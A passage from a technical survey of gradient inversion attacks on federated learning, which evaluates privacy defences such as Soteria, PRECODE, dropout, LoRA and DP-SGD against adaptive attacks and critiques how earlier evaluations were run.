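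The 2021 paper that introduced Soteria calls it a "provable defense" in its title, but Yue and colleagues point out that it has no provable privacy protection. Its designers supported it with tests in which the attacks of Zhu and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues failed. Those attacks try to match the whole gradient, so the false entries in Soteria's gradient lead the search towards the wrong image.

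Balunović and colleagues attacked Soteria by leaving the layer it defends out of the mismatch score. An attacker who doesn't know which layer that is can repeat the attack, leaving out a different layer each time. A stronger setting of Soteria would not help, because the attacker discards the whole layer however much of it the participant has changed.

The test used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and attacked one CIFAR-10 image at a time. Soteria protected a layer that held about 80% of the weights. The reconstructions were almost perfect early in training, because the remaining layers supplied about 2 million gradient values for an image of only 3,072 values. The attack also worked when Soteria protected the second-largest layer.

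Yue and colleagues broke Soteria without discarding any of the gradient. They reconstructed a distorted image from the false gradient, then cleaned it up with their image-repair network. This produced recognisable pictures from a batch of 16, with Soteria at the strongest setting its designers had used.

### Transformed images

Automatic transformation search (ATS) changes the training images instead of the network. It tests sequences of about three to six edits, such as rotations and colour changes, and scores each sequence by the trained network's accuracy and resistance to reconstruction. The participant then trains on images edited with the best sequences.

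The score comes from a trained network, so it does not measure leakage at the start of training. ATS had withstood the ordinary cosine attack in its designers' tests, but when Balunović and colleagues ran that attack during the first 1,000 training steps, they recovered large parts of the images. They explain that the gradients of a randomly initialised network are easier to invert, whatever the input. ATS did resist the attack later in training.

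Some of that later resistance may come from training alone. In the same group's tests of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, which did not involve ATS, the squared-distance attack's score fell from 21.8 dB before training to 18.6 dB after 500 steps. A participant also needs protection in every round, because a single revealing update is enough to expose an image. A dishonest server could send out a freshly initialised model late in training to recreate the early conditions.

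### A random bottleneck

PRECODE inserts a random step near the end of the network. A fully connected layer, the bottleneck, turns the image's representation z into the means and standard deviations of Gaussian variables (256 in the tests below). The network draws a value for each variable, and another layer turns these draws into a new representation for the classifier. The same image therefore produces a different gradient each time.

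This randomness disrupts an ordinary search because the bottleneck draws new values every time the attacker computes a dummy gradient, so the direction that reduces the mismatch keeps changing. In the paper that introduced PRECODE, the defence lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original images and the cosine attack's reconstructions from 1.00 to 0.01 on a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, and left accuracy almost unchanged. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

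Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input without a search, and the randomness cancels out. For the earlier neuron with input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), suppose the random draw changes c, the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's value, from −0.4 to 0.7. The weight gradient becomes (0.14, 0.63, 0.35) and the bias gradient becomes 0.7, so the division still gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). Balunović and colleagues used this method on a five-layer fully connected network with PRECODE and obtained a PSNR above 150 dB in every experiment. This corresponds to a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁵, so the copies were effectively exact.

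*Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022), by PRECODE's designers, responded that removing the bias parameters from fully connected layers prevents an attacker from dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, without harming accuracy. For a single image, this hides very little. The weight gradient (0.14, 0.63, 0.35) is still a multiple of the input, here the same picture at 70% of its brightness. An attacker who knows roughly how bright photographs are can correct the scale.

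The same paper presents a second attack on PRECODE that ignores the gradients of the bottleneck and every layer after it. On a fully connected network, this attack raised the SSIM from 0.01 back to 1.00 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the search took three to five times as many steps as on an unprotected network.

PRECODE protected other kinds of network better against this attack. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attacker's PSNR from 15.6 to 9.6 dB for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and from 16.3 to 10.2 dB for ResNet-18. For a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words, the PSNR fell from 31.0 to 10.8 dB.

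Other attacks succeeded where this one failed. Yue and colleagues matched the bottleneck's gradients instead of ignoring them, with no other change to their method, and recovered images close to the originals from LeNet. Luo and colleagues' adaptive attack, which also searches for the random draws, recovered MNIST digits almost exactly. Ignoring the random layers discards information, so the failure of the designers' attack on convolutional networks is weak evidence of how an attacker who keeps those layers and models the randomness would fare.

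Scheliga and colleagues proposed keeping the bottleneck and adding Gaussian noise to the gradients of all the layers before it. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, accuracy stayed at 59.6% and the SSIM fell to 0.17. Applying the same noise to the whole gradient, without a bottleneck, gave an SSIM of 0.63. On MNIST, the SSIM with the repaired defence was still 0.47, above the 0.4 that they treat as the limit for adequate privacy. They describe no clipping, so no finite ε applies.

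The repair also adds no noise to the gradient of the bottleneck, which is itself a fully connected layer. For a single image, every row of the bottleneck's weight gradient is a multiple of z, the representation of the private image. An attacker could read z from the gradient, up to a scale factor, and search for an image that produces the same z. All the tests of the repair used the attack that ignores the bottleneck, so they could not have detected this weakness.

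### Dropout

Many networks use dropout to avoid fitting their training data too closely. At each training step, dropout sets the output of each neuron in certain layers to zero with probability p and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. The pattern of dropped neurons, called the mask, differs for every example and step. The participant does not send the mask, so the attacker computes dummy gradients on a slightly different network from the one that produced the real gradient.

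Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, found that dropout appears to give excellent protection. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.25 reduced the SSIM of the cosine attack's reconstructions from 0.87 to 0.01 and raised the model's accuracy from 64.5% to 70.8%.

They then gave the attacker the true masks, and the SSIM rose to 0.93. A real attacker does not have the masks but can estimate them. The attack starts with random masks, treats each entry as a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks and the image together to reduce the gradient mismatch. A penalty keeps the proportion of dropped neurons close to p, which the attacker knows because it is part of the model's design. The table shows the SSIM of reconstructions from single images.

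| Network and images | Dropout rate | No dropout, ordinary attack | Dropout, ordinary attack | Dropout, masks estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

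In three of the five rows, the attacker did better with dropout than without it. Scheliga and colleagues saw the same effect when they supplied the true masks. They attribute it to the zeros that dropout leaves in the gradient. Once the attacker has the right mask, these entries match automatically, which leaves fewer values to fit.

Dropout masks are harder to estimate when there are more of them, and their number grows with the batch size, because each image has its own, and with the number of dropout layers, of which a transformer has many. On the small transformer, the SSIM fell below 0.6 at dropout rates of 0.5 or more with batches of four or more. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 70.8% at a dropout rate of 0.25 to 67.0% at 0.5 and 45.1% at 0.75. The attacked networks were randomly initialised, so the SSIM results describe the start of training, when leakage tends to be worst.

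Dropout can help an attacker who uses division. Scheliga and colleagues cite an earlier finding that dropout after a fully connected first layer makes larger batches easier to recover. Division works when a neuron is active for only one example, and dropout creates such neurons. If three examples activate a neuron and each has an independent dropout mask with p = 0.5, the neuron stays active for exactly one of them 37.5% of the time.

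### Choosing a resistant network

Some networks leak less than others, so a participant might choose one that is hard to attack. Meng and colleagues propose their vulnerability score for this purpose. The score is the largest norm of J, the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the pixels, over a set of private images. The table lists it alongside the PSNR, in decibels, that their diffusion attack reached on single images without noise.

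| Network | Score | Faces (CelebA) | Scenes (LSUN) | Varied objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 8.71 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 25.4 |
| VGG-16 | 10.74 | 40.8 | 22.8 | 29.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 18.51 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 20.85 | 45.1 | 34.4 | 25.1 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 52.73 | 43.4 | 38.3 | 28.0 |

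ResNet-18 stood out on all three datasets. Among the other five networks, higher scores mostly went with better reconstructions of scenes but did not predict the results for faces or ImageNet pictures.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. Its definition uses the worst image, but Meng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over 310 images and 1,000 random directions, which could hide a few highly vulnerable images. It also depends on the scale of the gradient. If the software multiplied every gradient by 0.01, the score would fall a hundredfold, but an attacker could undo the change by multiplying by 100. The size of J matters only relative to the noise, which is why the Fisher-information bound divides JᵀJ by the noise variance.

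A low PSNR does not guarantee privacy either, because the 10.8 dB for ResNet-18 is a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve, and a participant needs an upper limit. Yue and colleagues got consistent results on LeNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-18 when they reconstructed batches of 16 ImageNet pictures, so ResNet-18 did not stand out. They used smaller pictures and had removed batch normalisation, either of which could explain part of the difference. For the fully connected networks, even 45 dB may understate the leakage, because an attacker can recover the image exactly by division if the first layer has biases.

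### Large batches

Training already averages gradients over a batch, so this defence adds no overhead. It weakens search attacks, including the diffusion attack of Meng and colleagues. Larger batches protect much less when the first layer is fully connected. In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi reported that their cascading attack recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 pictures.

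Division needs a neuron that responds to exactly one example. Such neurons can occur even in large batches because real neurons respond unevenly. Some fire on almost every picture, while others fire only on unusual ones, such as very dark photographs. The attacker recovers the unusual pictures first and subtracts their contributions. Large batches had looked safe because, if each neuron responded to a random half of a batch of 100, the chance that a given neuron would respond to exactly one example would be about 10⁻²⁸.

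Diana and colleagues had proved that an attacker who recovers only isolated examples can get at most the corners of the batch's convex hull, meaning the examples that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. Subtracting the recovered examples gets around this limit, because examples inside the hull become corners once the outer ones are gone. The theorem was correct, but it covered only one family of attacks.

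The table gives the average share of each batch that a passive attacker recovered from an untrained network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 95% | 18% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 96% | 88% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 67% | 22% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 48% | 12% |
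| MNIST | 48% | 2% | 0.2% |

Recovery falls steeply between batch sizes of 128 and 256 because the cascade stops once every remaining neuron responds to at least two unknown examples. In one run on 256 examples, five rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples before the attack stalled at 61, about a quarter of the batch. The most unusual examples were the most exposed, so a low average recovery rate can hide a high risk for some people.

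The attack needs the gradient of a single step, not the result of several local steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it in 64-bit arithmetic with no defence. A modest amount of noise would probably stop this version, because the attacker accepts a candidate only if it closely fits the observed values, and every accepted error would spread to later subtractions. DP accounting does not count batch size as protection, because it assumes that the attacker knows the other examples. For a given amount of noise on the sum of clipped gradients, ρ is therefore the same for a batch of one as for a batch of a thousand.

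### Frozen embeddings and small adapters

A language model first looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. Only the rows for tokens in the batch have non-zero gradients, so anyone who sees the update can tell which tokens the participant used. Freezing the table, so that training doesn't change it, prevents this because the participant sends no gradient for it. Researchers had recommended freezing as a defence with little overhead, and dropout seemed to add further protection.

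Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, tested an attack called GRAB against both. GRAB alternates between two searches. The first adjusts numerical stand-ins for the tokens while estimating the dropout masks, as in the attack on vision transformers. The second rearranges the recovered tokens, position by position, to find the order whose gradient fits best. It can insert the padding tokens that fill up short texts, so the attacker does not need to know each text's length.

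With frozen embeddings and active dropout, the GRAB attack improved the recovery rate by up to 48.5% over the best earlier attack. In an easier benchmark setting, the improvement was up to 28.9%, and GRAB's highest recovery rate was 92.9%. These figures are best cases, and the earlier attack assumed that dropout was switched off, so part of the larger gap reflects that attack's poor handling of dropout. Freezing the embeddings hides their gradient, but the later layers still process the private text, so their gradients depend on it.

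Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes freezing much further by fixing all the large weight matrices of a trained model and learning a correction to some of them, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 384 × 384 matrix and a correction of rank 8, the participant sends gradients for 6,144 numbers instead of 147,456. This makes inversion harder, but an adapted model has many such corrections, and the gradients for even one contain more numbers than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

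*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA on vision transformers and found that existing attacks often produced distorted images or put patches in the wrong places. Positional embeddings encode where each patch belongs, and when they are frozen, the update contains no gradient for them.

In an attack published in November 2026, the server distributes a model with an extra set of trainable positional embeddings in nearly every block. The gradients of these embeddings help the attacker order the image patches, while an image generator keeps the result realistic. PSNR was 10.1 dB higher on CIFAR-10, 7.8 dB higher on CelebA faces and 11.7 dB higher on pictures of cars than in the same generator-based attack on a model without the extra embeddings.

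Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it discloses the architecture and then follows the protocol. That label is too generous, since the server designed the model to leak. The gains reflect what the extra embeddings reveal, so they do not show that an ordinary LoRA update leaks as much. Badiya and colleagues argue that participants would have little reason to refuse such a model, since it performs better and needs only 0.016% more computation. LoRA therefore protects participants only if they can trust whoever decides which parameters to train.

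### Why protecting one part is not enough

An attacker can ignore any part of an update, so distorting one layer does little good if the others stay exact. Similarly, an attacker who fails with updates from late rounds can use those from early rounds.

Randomness inside the network solves this problem only if it hides every part of the gradient. Dropout has a finite number of masks, so a given image can produce only a finite number of gradients on a given model. Two different images will generally share none of these gradients, so no finite ε holds for any δ below 1. PRECODE allows infinitely many gradients per image, but in a network with a fully connected first layer, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient in that layer always gives the same quotient.

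The differential privacy guarantee covers the complete release, so it also covers anything the attacker computes from part of it. In the running example of a clipped gradient with noise of variance 0.01, ρ is 50 for the whole update and at most 50 for any layer the attacker selects. This limit does not depend on the stage of training, the dropout rate or the number of trainable parameters.

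## Heuristic defences and tuned DP-SGD under the same test

A heuristic defence that leaks some information may still be the best choice if DP-SGD at the same accuracy would leak more. Few experiments have compared the two on equal terms. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr compared five heuristic defences with DP-SGD in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by a factor of about ten, and that none of the five could compete with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though DP-SGD's formal guarantee was vacuous at that setting.

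Their attacks used membership inference on trained models rather than gradient inversion, so the ranking does not transfer directly to shared gradients. However, most of the mistakes they found in earlier tests also occur in tests of gradient defences.

### Five defences and the attacks on them

A model is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about other examples, and membership attacks use this difference. Each of the five defences is meant to reduce it. The last column of the table shows what a server would still receive if participants used the same defence in federated learning.

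| Defence | How it works | What the server would still receive |
|---|---|---|
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level | Gradients of the private examples under a slightly different loss |
| HAMP | Trains towards less confident answers and disguises the confidence scores of the finished model | Gradients of the private examples with softened labels |
| SELENA | Trains many models on overlapping subsets, then trains a final model on predictions from those that had not seen each example | Gradients of the private examples |
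| Data-free distillation | Trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one on artificial images labelled by the first | Ordinary gradients from the first model's training |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns image features without labels, then trains a small classifier on them | Gradients of the private images |

An attack has to suit the defence. One that relies on confidence scores does badly against HAMP, which disguises them. An attacker can instead test for a mislabelled training example, such as a picture of a cat labelled "lorry", using only the predicted label. A model that classifies this picture as a lorry has almost certainly trained on it.

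The same mislabelled picture is a poor test of SELENA, because the final model learns the picture's label from models that were not trained on it. If the data also contains a near-copy, some models that were not trained on the copy were trained on the original, and they pass its wrong label on to the final model. Self-supervised learning does not use labels to learn features, so testing it requires an unusual image instead of a wrong label.

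### How an average hides total exposure

Researchers often report an attack's average success over all members of the training set. Suppose 10,000 people contribute data, and the attack is allowed to misclassify 0.1% of non-members as members. Under defence A, it identifies each member with probability 2%. Under defence B, it always identifies 100 particular people, and identifies each of the other 9,900 with probability 0.1%, the same as for non-members.

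The average detection rate for defence B is 1% × 100% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. Defence B therefore looks nearly twice as private as defence A, although it completely exposes 1% of the people. Average guessing accuracy makes the problem even harder to see. If an attacker is always right about 1% of people and tosses a coin for the rest, the accuracy is 50.5%, barely above chance. Aerni and colleagues make the same point with a defence that looks twice as private on average but leaks all of one person's data.

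Differential privacy does not allow this kind of averaging, because its bound must hold for every record. If δ is negligible, a detection rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires an ε of at least ln(1,000), or 6.9. An auditor looking only at the average would conclude that ε is at least ln(11), or 2.4.

Average image quality can mislead in the same way. If an attack reconstructs 99 photographs at 8 dB and one at 60 dB, the mean PSNR is 8.5 dB. A defence that held every reconstruction to 10 dB would look worse on this measure, although none of its reconstructions would be recognisable.

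### Planted examples

Measuring the risk to one particular person takes a lot of computation. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an auditor needs thousands of models trained without that person's data, because 1,000 models would produce only about one false alarm. The earlier audit with one mislabelled MNIST digit used 200,000 models.

Aerni and colleagues reduced the amount of computation by planting many vulnerable examples, called canaries, in the same training set. Each canary imitates the kind of record that a defence protects worst. Every model trains on a random selection of canaries, and the auditor pools the results. For example, 500 canaries and 64 models give 32,000 outcomes. If each canary is in half of the training sets, 16,000 of these outcomes are for non-members, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 mistakes.

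Pooling assumes that the canaries are about equally vulnerable. If a few are much easier to detect than the others, averaging again hides them. The pooled rate is still far more informative than an average over ordinary training data, most of which is easy to protect.

### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

Tests of DP-SGD often begin with a small ε and accept whatever accuracy results, which makes almost any heuristic defence look useful by comparison. Aerni and colleagues instead used the best available training techniques to reach high accuracy with DP-SGD and ignored the formal privacy guarantee. They describe the tuned DP-SGD as a strong heuristic defence, and it leaked less than the five other defences they tested.

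Clipping probably explains why so little noise helped. If a trained classifier gives the correct label of a typical picture a probability of 99%, the last-layer gradient for that label is the layer's input multiplied by −0.01. If someone gives the picture a wrong label to which the model assigns a probability of 1%, the factor becomes −0.99, so the gradient for the assigned label is about 99 times as large. Clipping to a small norm removes most of this difference. The noise then only has to hide a contribution of ordinary size, even if the formal worst-case guarantee remains very weak.

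Desfontaines observes in *Paper highlight*, a commentary on the study, that attacks are the only way to gauge how well an ad hoc defence works. For DP methods, attacks supplement a proof, which is useful when the privacy budget is very large. A comparison without DP-SGD therefore leaves out a competitor that any heuristic should have to beat.

### What carries over to gradients

A defence can prevent reconstruction without hiding membership, so the fact that DP-SGD beat a heuristic in the membership test does not show how the two would compare against gradient inversion. The attackers in the 2024 study also had only the finished model, whereas a server that receives updates sees every round. As the table above shows, all five defences would still send the server gradients computed on private data.

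The problems with averages, weak attacks and missing baselines affect both kinds of test equally. It is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent experiment on gradients, with adaptive inversion attacks, planted vulnerable images and a DP-SGD baseline tuned for accuracy and reported with its privacy budget. Several recent comparisons include a defence labelled DP but lack most of these features.

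*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026) tests five inversion attacks against eight conditions, including no defence, pruning, Soteria, OUTPOST and a new method, NODE. The model is a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, chosen because they make inversion easier, and it reaches 91.21% accuracy without a defence. DP-SGD with a noise scale of 0.001 performs poorly, while OUTPOST and dual gradient pruning do better.

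That noise scale is tiny. If it is the standard deviation per entry and each gradient has length at most 1, ρ is 500,000 for a single release. The poor result confirms that so little noise gives almost no protection, but it is little evidence of how well DP-SGD would protect the data at the largest noise scale that kept accuracy acceptable.

The DP baseline in *TIP* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the model's parameters during training. APG, another method in the same test, adds extra noise to selected layers. The paper describes no limit on how far one example can move the baseline's parameters, which DP-SGD requires, so beating this baseline would not show that a method beats DP-SGD.

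### A claim to beat DP-SGD at equal noise

In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) adjust the noise on each gradient entry and report a better balance between reconstruction error and training progress than DP-SGD achieves.

Their method starts from a lower bound on the attacker's squared error. Write g_i for the i-th gradient entry, ∇g_i for its derivatives with respect to the pixels, and v_i for the variance of the noise added to it. The entry contributes ‖∇g_i‖²/v_i to the Fisher information about the image, and its noise adds g_i²·v_i to the variance of the training loss after one step. Minimising the total information for a fixed total variance gives

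v_i = λ·‖∇g_i‖/|g_i|,

where λ sets the overall noise level. Entries that reveal much about the pixels but contribute little to training get the most noise. The theorem uses averages over the data distribution, but those are expensive to compute, so the implementation uses the values for the private batch itself.

The MNIST tests used a network with about 120,000 parameters and four participants, each holding 16 images of every batch of 64. At the same noise scale, the two methods gave similar protection against the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues, but the new method trained faster. It also gave a better trade-off on CIFAR-10, although reconstruction already failed there at noise scales above 0.001.

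For both methods, Chen and colleagues clip each gradient entry to between −1 and 1, whereas DP-SGD normally limits the length of the whole gradient. With 120,000 entries, a clipped gradient can still have a length of up to 346, which makes the formal guarantee extremely weak. The clipping probably had little effect on training, because ordinary entries are much smaller than 1.

The paper defines the noise scale as the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix. When the noise is uniform across entries, this equals the variance per entry times the square root of the number of entries. A scale of 0.1 then means a variance of about 0.0003 per entry, and ρ is at least 200 million. If each participant had clipped one example's whole gradient to length 1, the same noise would have given a ρ of about 1,700. The paper reports no ε for either method.

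The new method has no finite ε. Its noise depends on the private images, and the formula for the clipped version adds no noise to entries that reach the limit. An equal noise scale therefore does not mean an equal privacy budget.

The comparison also did not tune the two methods separately. Both used the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, and Chen and colleagues describe no search for the best DP-SGD settings. The comparison measured utility by training loss. In the trade-off plots, this was the loss after five updates on a single batch of 64 images for MNIST or 8 for CIFAR-10, which does not show how accurate a fully trained model would be on new images.

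The choice of attack also favoured the new defence. Chen and colleagues deliberately used an attack that treats all parameters equally, but an attacker who knows the defence would rely most on the gradient entries with the least noise. Suppose two entries have noise with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, and the attacker must choose between the true image and another whose gradient differs by 0.1 in both entries. An attacker who compares ordinary squared distances chooses correctly 54% of the time. Dividing each squared difference by the noise variance raises this to more than 99.9999%. The attacker can recompute the variances for each candidate image because the formula is public.

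The proof of the underlying lower bound also mishandles the term for the attacker's prior knowledge. It uses the smallest eigenvalue of the prior's information matrix where the inequality needs the largest. For example, if an image has two independent Gaussian pixels with variances 1 and 0.01, and the attacker learns nothing from the gradient, guessing the means gives an expected squared error of 1.01. But the formula, as the proof interprets it, gives a lower bound of 2. Using the largest eigenvalue makes the bound valid but lowers it to 0.02. Photographs vary little in many directions, so a corrected bound may be too small to be useful.

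The experiments support the narrower conclusion that noise fitted to the private batch can slow training less than uniform noise does and still resist an attack that does not account for the fitting.

### Error bounds for several defences

In *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to determine whether reconstruction fails because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. For a network with one hidden layer, they derived an upper bound on the error of a specific attack and a lower bound on the error of every attack.

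The attack uses the gradients of the output weights. When the input weights are random Gaussian, a suitable weighted sum of these gradients over all m neurons is close to a sum with one simple term per private image. Tensor decomposition separates the terms. For a batch of B images with d values each, the error is at most of order B·√(d/m), so wider networks leak more. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the gradient, every attack has a worst-case error of at least order σ·√(d/m).

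The table shows how defences change the two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. G is the gradient, and k, the larger of 1 and ‖G‖/C, is the factor by which clipping shortens it. For pruning, p̂ is the share of the gradient's sensitivity to the pixels that lies in the removed entries.

| Defence | Error of the attack at most | Error of every attack at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two local training steps | B·√(d/m) | σ·√(d/m) |
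| Gaussian noise | (B + σ)·√(d/m) | σ·√(d/m) |
| DP-SGD | (B + σk)·√(d/m) | σk·√(d/m) |
| Dropout at rate p | B·√(d/((1−p)m)) | σ·√(d/((1−p)m)) |
| Pruning | unknown | σ·√(d/((1−p̂)m)) |

The lower bounds assume noise even for defences that add none. If σ is zero, every entry in the last column is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for pruning or dropout alone. Pruning has no entry in the middle column because it makes the remaining weights non-Gaussian, so the proof for this attack no longer applies. The missing entry means that nobody has proved this attack works against pruning, and another attack may work very well.

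The other assumptions are also restrictive. The attack results require random weights and linearly independent images scaled to length 1. The batch size can grow only in proportion to the fourth root of d, which is about 7 for a CIFAR-10 image. If constants are ignored, the attack's bound for a batch of four such images falls below 1, the length of an image, only when the network has more than about 49,000 hidden neurons. The theory therefore describes the first step of training a very wide and shallow network.

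Liu and colleagues consider DP too strict for this problem. Their example is a linear model that reveals only the sum of the private images. The model satisfies no DP guarantee, yet nobody can separate the images without prior knowledge. But attackers have prior knowledge of photographs, and the sum gives no protection against an informed adversary.

They also prove that noise with variance proportional to m is enough for DP, and argue that this much noise would make the gradient useless. But that result concerns unclipped gradients, whose norm grows with the network's width. DP-SGD clips gradients, so its noise scale depends on the clipping norm rather than the width.

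Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained for one epoch on CIFAR-10. They ran four attacks against each defence and counted only the most successful, which is better than relying on a single attack. With batches of eight and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best attack had a root-mean-square error of 0.24 and the model's final training loss was 1.54. Pruning 90% of the entries gave a higher error, 0.29, and a much lower loss, 0.34. They concluded that pruning was the best defence they had tested.

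None of the four attacks pruned the dummy gradient in the same places as the real one, a simple adaptation that defeats pruning. The experiments also tested clipping and noise only separately, not together as DP-SGD, so they do not show how pruning compares with DP-SGD. They again used training loss to measure utility, and the measurements fluctuated. Pruning half the entries gave a lower loss (0.16) than pruning 30% (0.26), but this variation is too small to explain the gap between noise and pruning.

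### Stronger attacks on a related problem

Model inversion starts from a trained classifier instead of a gradient. The attacker picks a class, such as one person in a face-recognition model, and searches an image generator's outputs for a picture that the classifier assigns to that class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tested how much the reported strength of defences depended on the standard attack's settings.

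Two small changes to the attack left the generator and the models as they were. One replaced the attack's loss function, and the other raised its learning rate tenfold. One of the new losses sets the target for the chosen class at about 1.05 instead of 1, so a gradient of about −0.05 remains even when the model is completely confident, and the search keeps improving the picture.

The table gives the share of attacks on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, after which a separate classifier recognised the intended person.

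| Model | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |

NegLS appeared to prevent 87% of otherwise successful reconstructions under the standard attack, but this fell to 29% under the stronger attacks. Every defence in the table still gave some protection, and TL-DMI and MID retained more of theirs than NegLS did. The results also varied with the data. On CelebA faces, the success rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9% under the stronger attacks.

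The results also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. For a model trained to resist small deliberate changes to its inputs, the standard classifier recognised 43% of the reconstructed people, while a second classifier, also trained to resist such changes, recognised 90% in the same pictures. For the undefended model, the second classifier recognised fewer people than the first. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as ground truth, and recommend using more than one.

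The study provides indirect evidence about gradient inversion and has no DP-SGD baseline. But it shows that the problem found in 2024 persists in a neighbouring field, where designers kept testing new defences against a fixed attack.

### The case for heuristics

The best argument for heuristic defences is that they can preserve more accuracy than DP. Cyffers (2025) defends DP in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, but notes that a fully private ImageNet classifier reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with around 90% without privacy. A hospital that cannot accept such a loss may prefer a heuristic defence to none. DP-SGD also clips each example's gradient separately, which takes memory and computing time that small devices may lack.

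Real attacks may also be weaker than laboratory ones. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that gradient inversion poses a limited threat to practical systems. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* reports a similar conclusion by Josep Domingo-Ferrer, but about what attacks can extract from a trained model rather than what a server can read in individual updates.

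If the threat of data reconstruction is small, strong noise may be unnecessary. But DP-SGD with weak noise may preserve accuracy too, so this is not a reason to prefer heuristic defences. Any assessment that the threat is small depends on the attacks known at the time.

Some heuristics are meant to avoid testing one attack after another. *From Risk to Resilience* estimates the risk for each example from the derivatives that link the shared update to the data, without choosing an attack. It also proposes two forms of adaptive noise and reports that they improve privacy without harming accuracy. Smith and colleagues found that models that resist small deliberate changes to their inputs tend to leak more under model inversion, so this robustness is another indicator of risk. Such measures can help a designer find weak points with little computation, but a correlation or a local estimate does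 not limit what an unknown attack can do.

### Is a very large budget still a guarantee?

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, complained that developers often chose a large ε to keep a model useful, with little understanding of how much privacy remained. Opponents of DP sometimes go further and argue that if nobody can interpret ε, a simpler method is just as good.

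Cyffers rejects that conclusion, arguing that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method and that leaving ε out of the report does not make it easier to understand. In her view, designers should have to show that an uncertified method is safe, but people often demand that critics break it instead. Each such method may need its own attack, and researchers have little incentive to build one. Even a successful attack may not stop people from promoting the method. She cites InstaHide, a defence that mixes images, whose promoters kept advertising its privacy after others had shown that the data could be fully reconstructed.

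She also argues that a large ε can give more protection than it seems to. Suppose people report a favourite emoji from a list of 3,790, and software sometimes replaces the answer with a random one. With ε = ln(3), or about 1.1, the report is true only 0.08% of the time. Making it true 75% of the time takes an ε of about 9.3, compared with 1.1 for a yes-or-no question. The number of possible answers matters for the same reason that κ matters in reconstruction.

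DP-SGD with a privacy budget this large is itself a heuristic, because a vacuous guarantee rules nothing out. Aerni and colleagues describe their own DP-SGD baseline as heuristic. With a ρ of 500,000, no theorem rules out an attacker recovering a CIFAR-10 picture almost exactly, so confidence in that setting has to come from failed attacks, as it does for pruning.

Whether the objection holds depends on which attack the guarantee is meant to prevent. The running example's ε of 98 is vacuous against membership inference but still limits the recovery of a target with thousands of independent values. A claim that a guarantee is vacuous is therefore incomplete without the attack, just as a reported ε is incomplete without the protected unit.

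Even a privacy budget too large to rule out any attack of interest has some practical value. It lets a designer add up the privacy loss across releases, compare two noise levels and see how much more noise a meaningful guarantee would need. A tighter proof may also lower the budget later. None of this protects current participants, so it does not justify advertising the model as private.

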